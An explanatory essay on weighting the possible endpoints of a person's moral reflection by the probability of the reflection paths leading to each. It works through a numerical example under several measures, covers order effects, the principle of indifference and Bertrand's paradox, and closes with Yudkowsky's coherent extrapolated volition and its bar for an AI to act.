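# Weighting the endpoints of moral reflection by how likely each path of reflection is

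## Reflection paths, endpoints and weights

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person or group would value after a specified course of learning and reflection. People's present wishes can be a poor guide to what would satisfy them, because people make mistakes about what they want and often recognize those mistakes once they know more. In the easiest cases, the person is only missing a fact. In an example from *normative extrapolated volition*, an article on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the idea, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you expect the friend would have asked for it had they known what was there. Harder cases involve a change in the person's aims. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over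 time.

Writers on ethics sometimes refer to a person's "idealized values". *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* glosses these as what someone would value if "perfectly wise and informed", and explains the phrase by describing a procedure for moral reflection that the person might hypothetically go through. An idealization procedure specifies the conditions and steps under which one extrapolates someone's values. It has to be stated clearly because, as *Whose expected value?* points out, it is hard to know what "the ideal" agent means until somebody says which process of reflection produces it.

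A problem arises if the same person, following the same procedure, could reach different moral views depending on which arguments they met and in what order. One response is to keep all of these endpoints and weight each by the total probability of the paths of reflection that lead to it.

### Steps, paths and endpoints

Suppose Mara eats meat without thinking about it and has never asked whether people born five hundred years from now have any claim on her. She first hears the argument that pain matters whoever feels it. She stops eating meat, and from then on she thinks ethics is mainly about sparing creatures pain. When a friend later argues that future people count as much as present ones, she agrees, but concludes that her duty is to keep the future free of suffering. Now suppose she hears the friend's argument first. She comes to care most about humanity lasting and flourishing, and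 when she later hears the argument about pain, she agrees that cruelty to animals is bad but ranks preventing it well below the survival of civilization. Mara hears the same two arguments in both cases, but if no further argument would change her mind in either, the order leaves her with permanently different values.

A *reflection step* is one change in a person's values or moral views, such as a change in Mara's views after she hears one argument. A *reflection path* is a sequence of reflection steps from the present values to an endpoint, and an *endpoint* is a set of values that further reflection of the specified kind leaves unchanged. An endpoint is *reachable* for Mara if at least one path leads to it from her present values. Whether a set of values is an endpoint depends on what the reflection procedure includes. Values that no amount of reading would change may change after a month's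 work in a slaughterhouse. Reachability also depends on the starting point, so Mara's brother may be able to reach endpoints that no argument would bring her to.

At least one controlled experiment has found steps of this sort. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and met teaching assistants for a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, against 29% of those who had studied charity, according to UC Riverside (2020). The researchers chose the topic partly because people change their minds about it more readily than about others, so the 14-point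 gap is no guide to moral arguments in general. The gap also doesn't give the probability that a single person's reflection will include such a step, because it could arise if many students each had a modest chance of changing their minds, or if one in seven was certain to and the rest had no chance.

### Why reflection may end in more than one place

The standard account of how moral reflection works is *reflective equilibrium*, a method that Nelson Goodman proposed and John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgments, looks for principles that would account for them, and revises the judgments or the principles until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form, which permits only minor changes to the initial judgments, from the wide form that Rawls and most of his followers favor. In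 the wide form, a person weighs many rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields, and may revise anything, even converting to the outlook of a Marx or a Nietzsche. An equilibrium is a natural candidate for an endpoint, but it may not be one, because a single new argument can upset a narrow equilibrium.

The method doesn't guarantee a single result, because when a judgment and a principle clash, either can give way. Mara might believe both that eating beef is fine and that nobody should cause serious pain for a slight pleasure. She can give up her judgment about beef or restrict the principle to human pain. Either change restores agreement. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) note in *Reflective equilibrium* that the rules of the process leave some choices to the agent. They also summarize computer simulations by Andreas Freivogel in which a single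 agent fairly often, but not always, reached one result, and agents who began with different views agreed much less often.

Rawls acknowledged that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles a person settles on. He set such questions aside on the ground that the method is a kind of psychology and does not presuppose objective moral truths. T. M. Scanlon, discussing two people who reach conflicting equilibria, proposes going back over the decisions that led to each. If one is content with all of those decisions, he thinks one should accept the pluralist conclusion that both views may be equally justified. Critics complain that a procedure with several possible results gives an arbitrary answer or none. Scanlon's proposal partly answers the charge that such results lack justification, but it helps Mara less, because she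 may have two justified endpoints and still have to decide how to act.

The order in which people consider cases can affect their moral judgments, even among philosophers, who might be expected to resist it. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Many of them judged two cases in random order. In Switch, one diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Push, one saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Of those who saw Switch first, 24% rated the two acts as morally alike, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. The effect was about as large among philosophers as among everyone else, and it was no smaller among the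 half of participants who were told to reflect carefully and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

These judgments concern single cases and were made minutes apart. A lasting change of principle would be more informative about where someone's reflection ends, but the evidence for such changes is shaky. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed. One was the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first, and 46% after seeing Push first. The later experiment did not reproduce this difference. Endorsement was 59% after Switch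 and 62% after Push or a close variant of it, although the subgroup tested under conditions nearest to the original was too small for a fair comparison.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can also answer that a thorough reflector would learn about order effects and correct for them. They may be right. The experiments make it plausible that a given step of reflection can depend on what came before it, but they don't show how much of that dependence would survive years of further argument.

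### The weighting proposal

Suppose that some of it would, and that Mara has several reachable endpoints. To weight them one needs a *measure over paths*, a rule that assigns each reflection path, or set of paths, a share of a total of one. An *endpoint weight* is then the summed measure of all reflection paths that end at a given endpoint. In symbols, with μ(p) for the measure of a path p and w(e) for the weight of an endpoint e:

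w(e) = Σ μ(p), summed over all paths p that end at e

If one pictures reflection as a branching tree, the measure of a path follows from the chances at its forks. The *Decision Theory FAQ* states the general rule for such trees: the probabilities of the branches leaving any one node sum to one, and multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of arriving at a later node. For a path with steps s₁ to sₙ this comes to

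μ(p) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the chance of a step given the steps before it. That dependence on earlier steps is where order comes in: Mara is less likely to put the survival of humanity first if she has already built her ethics around pain. Because the measures of separate paths add up, an endpoint can be heavy on account of one very probable path or of a great many improbable ones. Some reflection might also go round in circles and never settle. It then has no endpoint, and whoever sets up the measure must decide whether to leave those cases out and rescale the rest.

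Brian Tomasik tentatively suggests an approach of this kind in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), but cautions that the relative numbers of different stable outcomes would depend on how one sets up the process.

One alternative to weighting the endpoints is to treat a single endpoint as correct and disregard the others. A second is to act only where all the endpoints agree. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a very advanced AI should aim at, is similar to the second and requires a high level of agreement among many people. If every path led to the same endpoint, that endpoint would have a weight of one and all three approaches would give the same advice. That is a lot to hope for, especially across a whole society. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how humanity might reach a very good future, argues that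 partial agreement followed by trade or compromise is more promising than general convergence on the right moral view.

Weighting is attractive partly because it uses all the available information about where a person's reflection might lead. Picking one endpoint discards what is known about the rest, which is hard to defend when two endpoints are about equally likely and nothing else separates them. Waiting for unanimity lets any single endpoint block a conclusion, even one the person would reach only through an unlikely series of books and conversations. Weighting counts every reachable endpoint but gives very unlikely ones little influence. However, it is only as good as the measure that sets the weights, and a measure that assigns a path zero weight ignores that path.

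### Three choices the formula leaves open

Anyone using the formula first has to decide what counts as a step of reflection, how to assign probabilities to the paths, and how to combine the weighted endpoints into a decision.

The choice of which steps to allow determines which paths exist. Yudkowsky's version of extrapolation separates valid arguments from things that merely change a person's mind, such as, in the extreme case, a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. Hardly anyone would allow the spirals, but it is much harder to separate a moving sermon from a manipulative one. One suggestion is to use conditions that people would themselves endorse. Mara's present views about what makes an argument fair may differ from those she would hold after reflection, so one must also specify whose endorsement counts.

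Less obvious restrictions also rule out paths. Rawls proposed discarding judgments in which a person has little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, unsure pull toward equality and liberty. Discarding this person's unsure judgments at the start rules out the paths on which those judgments might have gained support and grown stronger. A measure that treats all steps alike will also give different weights depending on whether a book that changes Mara's mind counts as one step or as a dozen, one for each chapter that shifted her views a little.

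If the measure is a forecast of how likely Mara is to travel this path, it concerns a hypothetical life, since nobody expects her to reflect for a thousand years, and somebody has to fill in the details of that life. The probability of a step also combines the chance that she meets an argument with the chance that she responds to it in a certain way. Her response depends on her psychology, but when she meets the argument may depend on accidents such as a friend's reading habits. One could keep these accidents in, as a realistic forecast would, give every order of the arguments equal probability, or choose the order oneself. Some philosophers have proposed a "directed" reflective equilibrium that takes up cases in a set sequence, which amounts to putting the whole measure on paths that follow that sequence. All three approaches satisfy the formula, and they can produce different weights for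 the same person.

Once Mara has her weights, she still has to decide how to act, and her endpoints may support different actions. The literature on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, offers several rules, and the Effective Altruism Forum's *Moral uncertainty* lists the main ones. Under "my favorite theory", she would follow only the endpoint with the most weight. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness, she would take a weighted average of how good each option is according to each endpoint, so a light endpoint could outweigh a heavy one if far more is at stake according to the light one. Under the parliamentary approach, imagined delegates for the different views bargain and vote. None of these rules is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls it unclear how, if at all, expected utility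 theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself, and gives diet as an example of a practical choice that may depend on how people handle doubt about the moral status of animals.

These rules were designed for credences, which are how likely a person thinks each theory is to be true. An endpoint weight is instead the share of a person's possible reflection that ends at a certain set of values. Using endpoint weights in place of credences assumes that the values Mara is more likely to reach should, for that reason, have more influence on what she does now.

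## A small reflection process under several measures

We can work through Mara's case with made-up probabilities. Argument A is that pain matters whoever feels it, and argument B is that future people count as much as present ones. Mara can end up caring mainly about preventing suffering (X), caring mainly about humanity's survival (Y), or keeping her old view (Z).

Mara's reflection can follow seven paths. If she hears A first, she accepts it with probability 0.8 and settles at X, where hearing B no longer changes her view. If she rejects A, she accepts B with probability 0.5 and ends at Y, and otherwise keeps her old view, Z. If she hears B first, she accepts it with probability 0.6. After accepting B, she accepts A with probability 0.25 and ends at X, and otherwise ends at Y. If she rejects B, she accepts A with probability 0.5 and ends at X, and otherwise ends at Z.

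| Path | First argument | Mara's responses | Endpoint | Probability, given that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | accepts A | X | 0.8 |
| 2 | A | rejects A, accepts B | Y | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 3 | A | rejects A, rejects B | Z | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 4 | B | accepts B, then A converts her | X | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| 5 | B | accepts B, A fails to convert her | Y | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| 6 | B | rejects B, accepts A | X | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
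| 7 | B | rejects B, rejects A | Z | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

If the two orders are equally likely, each figure in the last column counts for half:

w(X) = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.15 + 0.2) = 0.575

w(Y) = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.45) = 0.275

w(Z) = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15

The order matters here only because Mara's response to one argument depends on how she responded to the other. A brings her to X with probability 0.8 when it comes first, but with probability 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 when it comes second. Suppose instead that A had a 0.8 chance of persuading her and B a 0.6 chance, whatever she had heard before, and that accepting A always led to X. Both orders would then give X a probability of 0.8, Y 0.12 and Z 0.08.

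### Equal shares of what?

Someone who distrusts these probabilities might count paths or endpoints instead. Three of the seven paths end at X, two at Y and two at Z, so weighting every path equally gives X a weight of 3/7 and the other two 2/7 each. Weighting every endpoint equally gives each 1/3. X therefore has the most weight if we count paths, but only as much as Mara's old view if we count endpoints.

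The count of seven also depends on how we divide the paths. Path 1 stops when Mara accepts A, but she will presumably still hear B, and she could stay at X whether or not she finds it convincing. If we count those as two paths, there are eight in all, four of them ending at X, and the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though Mara is no more likely to reach X than before. When the weights come from probabilities, the same split doesn't change them, because the two new paths share the old path's probability of 0.8.

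Another option is to divide the weight equally at every fork, so that each order gets half, and acceptance and rejection each get half of the weight that reaches their fork. This gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 whether or not path 1 splits in two. But the weights can change if one branch of a fork is counted as several. If "accepts A out of sympathy" and "accepts A because the reasoning is sound" are separate branches next to "rejects A", then 2/3 of the reflection that starts with A ends at X, up from 1/2.

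The usual justification for equal shares is the *principle of indifference*: if you know of no reason to favor one alternative over another, you should give them equal probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle but criticized it. It has long-known problems, and the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* gives a simple example. If you know nothing about an object's color, red and not red each get a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue also get 1/2 each, so the three colors total 3/2, but total probability can't exceed 1.

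Dividing only among alternatives that have no further parts might repair this for a die, where those alternatives are the six faces. For a reflection path, it is hard to say what they would be, because one can always add detail, such as which chapter persuaded Mara or what she thought of the argument a week later. *Typical Worlds* (2019) describes a similar problem in a version of quantum mechanics in which the state of the world divides into branches. The theory does not specify one correct way of dividing it, so "give each of the n branches a probability of 1/n" is not yet a definite instruction. If one picks out the branches by their measurement records and counts them, the result typically disagrees with the quantum probabilities.

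The choice between counting paths and counting endpoints has a close parallel in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out. If three objects each either have or lack some property, there are eight complete descriptions of the three. Giving each description an equal share would make the probability of "all three have it" 1/8. Carnap instead grouped the descriptions by how many objects have the property, gave each of the four groups 1/4, and divided each group's share among its members. "All three have it" is the only description in its group, so it gets the full 1/4.

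Carnap's reason was that descriptions in the same group differ only in which object bears which name. That reason doesn't apply well to Mara's paths. On path 1 she goes straight to X, and on path 4 she gets there after becoming convinced that the future matters most. Those are different histories, and some people would find her conversion on path 4 more telling because she overcame a rival conviction. Infinitely many other measures would also have served Carnap's purpose, which was to let probabilities respond sensibly to experience. Measures that favor paths with simple descriptions require a comparable choice of the language used to describe them.

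The principle can still be useful. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, assigning 1/3 to each door is hard to dispute. But the rules of the game define those three alternatives, and nothing in Mara's life determines that there are seven.

### When the unknown is a continuous quantity

The principle of indifference has a sharper form of the same problem when the unknown can take any value in a range, because then the alternatives can't be counted. Bas van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Spreading the probability evenly over side length gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot. But those same cubes are the ones with a face area of at most 1/4 of a square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so spreading the probability evenly over area gives 1/4, and over volume 1/8.

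One such quantity in Mara's case is p, the probability that she hears A first. If nothing is known about p and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its average is 1/2, and X again gets 0.575. Now suppose Mara hears A first only if two friends both keep quiet about B, each independently with the same unknown probability r, so p = r². If every value of r is equally likely, the average of p is 1/3, and X gets (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.35) = 0.5. Ignorance about the friends therefore leads to different weights from ignorance about the order, even though the two sound like the same thing.

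The classic case is *Bertrand's paradox*, which the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, goes through the three standard answers. The probability is 1/3 if one end of the chord is fixed at a corner of the triangle and its angle varies evenly, 1/2 if its direction is fixed and its distance from the center varies evenly, and 1/4 if its midpoint falls evenly over the area of the circle.

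These three are not the only possibilities. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) interprets the principle of indifference as requiring here only that rotating the circle leave the probabilities unchanged, and it proves that this condition is consistent with any answer from 0 to 1.

Defenders of the principle have replied in two main ways. The first reply is that Bertrand's question is vague. Marinoff (1994) argues this in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* and considers clearly stated variations instead. The second reply uses symmetry to look for a single right answer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed being indifferent to every detail that the problem leaves open, so that equivalent versions of it must receive the same probabilities. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) objects that this too depends on how the chords are selected. Shackel rejects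 both replies and thinks that Jaynes in effect solves a narrower problem instead of Bertrand's. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox as a proof that relabeling the possibilities need not preserve their probabilities. In Mara's case, the move from r to p is such a relabeling.

This dispute is still open, but someone weighting endpoints may not need to settle it. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle, provided one applies it at the level where the randomization occurs. Shackel, who thinks the paradox refutes the general principle, allows that particular physical situations could well have definite answers. His examples are the chords traced by birds flying over a circular flower bed and by gas particles moving between collisions with the wall of a round container. He considers such cases irrelevant, since the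 principle was supposed to work from ignorance alone. They matter for Mara, though, because they suggest replacing "a random course of reflection" with a description of how arguments actually reach her.

Physics offers some support for working this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that three standard rules for how particles occupy states each give equal probability to a different set of alternatives. One rule is right for photons, another for electrons, and the third for no known particle. Physicists had to learn which rule applies to which particle from how the particles behave, because they could not have worked it out from the principle of indifference.

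### Specifying the environment

The probabilities in the table are *causal* in the sense that they describe how Mara would respond to an argument in given circumstances. They don't yet determine the endpoint weights. For that, someone must also specify her environment: which arguments she will meet, in what order, and when she will stop. With p as the probability that A comes first, the weights are

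w(X) = 0.8p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.35 + 0.45p

w(Y) = 0.1p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 − 0.35p

w(Z) = 0.1p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 − 0.1p

Suppose that A comes in two wordings, that B comes in one, and that Mara's first item is an even draw from the three. Suppose too that the wordings are equally persuasive and that hearing the second adds nothing to the first. Then p is 2/3, and the weights are

w(X) = 0.35 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.65

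w(Y) = 0.45 − 0.35 × 2/3 ≈ 0.217

w(Z) = 0.2 − 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.133

X's weight has risen by 0.075 because argument A was written out twice. Whether that is a mistake depends on why we assume an even draw. If Mara will pick one of three pamphlets off a table without looking, A's extra pamphlet makes her more likely to read A first, and the new weights are correct. If we assume an even draw only because we don't know what she will hear, we are applying the principle of indifference again, and could just as well assume an even draw between the two arguments.

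Equal persuasiveness is a generous assumption. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment with randomly ordered moral dilemmas also included a choice between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the options were described by how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when equivalent options were described by how many would be saved. Two wordings of A could differ in the same way, so Mara's chance of accepting A could depend on which one she read.

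A stopping rule can matter as much as the wording. If reflection ends after a single argument, Mara reaches X only by hearing A and accepting it, and Y only by hearing B and accepting it. Every rejection leaves her at Z. With the two orders equally likely, that gives

w(X) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

w(Y) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

w(Z) = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3

The weight on her old view has doubled, from 0.15 to 0.3. The weight on X falls because Mara can no longer reach X after hearing B, and the weight on Y rises slightly because A can no longer bring her back from Y.

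Finally, suppose B always comes first, perhaps because Mara's school teaches it and people tend to meet A later. Then p is 0, and adding up the last four rows of the table by endpoint gives weights of 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 for X, 0.45 for Y and 0.2 for Z, so Y now has the largest weight.

| Model | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders equally likely | 0.575 | 0.275 | 0.15 | X, Y, Z |
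| Seven paths count equally | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 | X, then Y and Z tied |
| Endpoints count equally | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | all tied |
| A in two wordings | 0.65 | 0.217 | 0.133 | X, Y, Z |
| Stop after one argument | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | X, then Y and Z tied |
| B always first | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.2 | Y, X, Z |

Only the last of these models puts another endpoint ahead of X. The second wording of A doesn't change the ranking, and the early stop keeps X first but leaves Y and Z tied. If Mara hears both arguments, X beats Y when 0.35 + 0.45p is greater than 0.45 − 0.35p, or when p is above 0.125. That is a wide margin, since an even draw from seven wordings of B and one of A would only bring X and Y level, and it would take an eighth wording of B to put Y ahead. X's lead is also fairly safe against errors about Mara herself. If the two orders are equally likely, her chance of accepting A when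 it comes first would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.4 for Y to catch up.

Two changes that each leave X in the lead can together put it last, so testing them separately would miss the reversal. If B has two wordings and A has one, p is 1/3. When Mara hears both arguments, X still leads with 0.5, against 0.333 for Y and 0.167 for Z. If she instead stops after the first argument, X falls to 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.267, Y rises to 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, and Z gets the remaining 0.333. Stopping early left X in the lead when the orders were equally likely, but it raises the value of p above which X beats Y from 0.125 to about 0.43.

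Such reversals can happen with real judgments too. In another part of their experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman paired a runaway boxcar case that involves flipping a switch with one that involves dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor. Of the participants who saw the switch case first, 46% rated the two acts as morally alike, compared with 70% of those who saw the trapdoor case first. An even mix of the two orders would put the figure at 58%, but it would fall below half if more than five in six people saw the switch case first. The amount of reflection also made a difference. In the half of the sample that had to pause and reflect, 39% rated the two acts in their pair as alike, compared with 54% in the other half. These are answers to a questionnaire, not endpoints of reflection, but they suggest that order and stopping rules matter for real judgments as well as for invented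 numbers.

Nobody may be able to say how likely Mara is to hear A first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the principle of indifference think that complete ignorance calls for a range of probabilities, or for none at all. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, X has a weight between 0.35 and 0.8, Y between 0.1 and 0.45, and Z between 0.1 and 0.2. X has more weight than Y only if p is above one in eight, so choosing between them requires finding out whether it is. Z never has more weight than either, and it ties with Y only if A is certain to come first. So long as Mara hears both arguments and the response probabilities are right, her old view, Z, is therefore her least likely endpoint, or tied for it, whatever the order.

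## Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition and its bar for acting

If Mara weighted her endpoints, each would have some influence on what she does now. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the same kind of probability is mainly a reason for restraint. The harder it is to predict what people would want after reflection, the less an AI should do on their behalf.

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He wanted to avoid building the programmers' own moral opinions into the future. He meant CEV as an initial "dynamic", his term for the procedure that works out people's volitions. Its main task would be to find out what sort of AI, if any, people would want, and it could then rewrite or replace itself.

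A person's volition, as opposed to their decision, is what they would choose if they knew better. For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they want to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The AI would also model people as if they had "grown up farther together", influencing one another along the way.

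This idealization procedure leaves open which arguments people hear and in what order. Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish it to, which could lead to a regress.

The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes the early objection that learning replaces a person's wishes instead of revealing them. A hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief might have cared about abstract mathematics if he had been educated differently. A reply under the post points out that the AI would ask the educated self what the earlier self should want. The educated self could recommend something it no longer wants, just as someone can recommend a film they have no desire to see again. This answers the objection for wishes that disappear only because knowledge has satisfied them, but the educated self would still base its advice on its new values.

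### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three quantities that can make an extrapolated volition a poor basis for action. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* is unpredictability. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one. The 30% could come from quantum randomness, from facts nobody knows, or from calculations too hard to carry out. An AI could learn more and reduce the spread that comes from ignorance, but it could not remove the quantum part.

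Yudkowsky gives no formula for spread, and reasonable formulas can rank the same two people differently. With both orders of the arguments equally likely, Mara's endpoints had weights of 0.575, 0.275 and 0.15. She has less spread than someone split evenly between two endpoints if spread is the chance that the best single guess is wrong (0.425 against 0.5), but more if it is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory (about 1.38 bits against 1).

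*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, if you got a banana you wouldn't want it, but if you didn't get one you would complain that you had wanted it. A muddled volition can still be perfectly predictable, since an observer may be certain that you will be unhappy either way.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to your present self, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find the result incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous. A value can be very distant and still have little spread if every path of reflection leads to it.

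Further extrapolation can increase or reduce spread. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may be unpredictable in hundreds of other choices that depend on that decision. But someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

### Agreement, opposition and the bar for acting

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions have little spread or muddle on the matter and face no strong disagreement. It increases as more people actively agree and as they support the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition reduces it less.

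Coherence therefore depends on more than how many people share a preference. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. If each side's weight were its number of people times how strongly each one cared, the 10% would need to care six times as much per person to match the 60%, or less if the majority's muddle also counted against it. Yudkowsky doesn't propose this or any other formula, and says only that the variables are matters of degree.

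He also thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, so an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The narrower the range of futures people want to avoid, the less consensus it takes to rule it out, and the more distant the future selves whose warning is enough. Steering into a narrower range takes more consensus. This makes sense if the aim is to leave humanity free to choose, because ruling out a narrow range leaves almost all futures available, while steering into one closes off almost all of them.

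Distance and spread also weaken the case for "do this" faster than the case for "don't do that". Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one alive could understand. He doubts that this justifies encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably justifies stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. A simple weighted average would recommend both, since an 80% chance of a huge value outweighs most ordinary reasons. Under his rule, the AI needs a stronger case before it acts on "do this", because the people affected cannot check the reasoning.

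It isn't always clear which side of the line a policy falls on. A ban on destroying cheesecakes prevents a loss, but it also interferes with anyone who wants to destroy one. For Mara, a rule against cruelty to animals and a rule against interfering with her dinner are both a "no". Applying the asymmetry requires an account of what would happen by default, and the choice of account could change what is protected.

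If spread and muddle together become too great, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown rather than guess. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky gives no numerical threshold for when an AI may act. The 30%, the 80%, and the 10% against 60% are illustrations, so the proposal doesn't settle whether a weight of 0.575 on Mara's first endpoint would be enough.

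### Eighty percent of people and an 80% chance

The cheesecake figure is a probability about what future selves will value, whereas the 60% and 10% are shares of the population. Yudkowsky combines the two kinds of number when he discusses how accurate an extrapolation must be. He thinks perfectly predicting a person is impossible because quantum events can send the same person down different paths. But an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. Here, about 80% is the share of people who agree, and 99% is the AI's confidence in its estimate of that share. The AI could be just as confident that people would be evenly split.

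An 80% chance of agreement is easy to confuse with 80% of people agreeing. An invented population of 1,000 people considering a single proposal can illustrate the difference.

| Case | What reflection does | Share who agree in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camps | 800 people are certain to agree and 200 are certain to disagree | Exactly 80% |
| Separate chances | Each person independently has an 80% chance of agreeing | About 77% to 83%, with 99% confidence |
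| One shared chance | A single event makes everyone agree, with probability 0.8, or makes everyone disagree | 100% or 0% |

The expected share in favor is 80% in every case. With fixed camps, nobody's view has any spread, but 200 people are firmly opposed, and their opposition might be strong enough to block the proposal. With separate chances, the AI can closely predict the total but not any individual's view. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence requires individual volitions with little spread, so this population seems to fall short of it even though its final vote is almost certain. With one shared chance, people will all agree, but there is a one in five chance that they will all oppose the proposal.

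If the chances are independent, the range narrows as the population grows. About 2,650 people would be enough to narrow it to Yudkowsky's 78% to 82%, and with billions of people the total would be almost exactly 80%. He expects a similar effect, suggesting that an AI might predict a planet's volition much more reliably than any one person's.

That hope depends on individual accidents canceling out, but his condition that people grow up farther together makes this less likely, because they would hear many of the same arguments, often in the same order. If Mara's whole society learns about future people before it learns about animal pain, that order affects everyone, and adding more people doesn't average out its effect. In a realistic population, the accidents would probably be partly independent and partly shared. The width of the AI's range would then depend mainly on how strongly people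 influence one another, which a survey of their present opinions would not measure.

### What to do about several endpoints

Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He describes the extrapolation as producing a range of possibilities, since a single answer may not exist even in principle. He guesses that people would want the AI to "satisfice" this range, meaning choose something good enough across the possibilities instead of the best option for any one of them. He imagines the AI giving civilization emergency first aid and leaving the larger decisions to humanity.

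Satisficing rules out some choices that a weighted average would allow, such as an option that is superb by the standards of the endpoint with the most weight but terrible by those of another. Its drawback is that waiting does harm, and how much depends on which endpoint is used to judge it. While Mara keeps her options open, she may go on eating meat, which is a serious harm if she would end up caring mainly about suffering but a minor one if she would put humanity's survival first.

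The programmers' choices can also lead to different endpoints. Acceptable starting designs might converge on essentially the same final design, or they might settle into different ones, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky suggests the AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one clearly stands out. If none does, he is content with any of them, as long as the result is what he calls a "Nice Place to Live".

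He takes the same view of pure accidents. The result might depend on the random numbers used to start the program, or on a bird chirping outside the programmers' window. He sees little point in fighting over this, and jokes that he will roll thirteen dice to set the numbers and then auction them on eBay. If people agree that they want a particular number, they can have CEV switch to it. Leaving the choice to dice is a lottery in which each endpoint's chance of being chosen equals its weight. This is reasonable if all the endpoints are good, but it gives no protection if one of them is a disaster.

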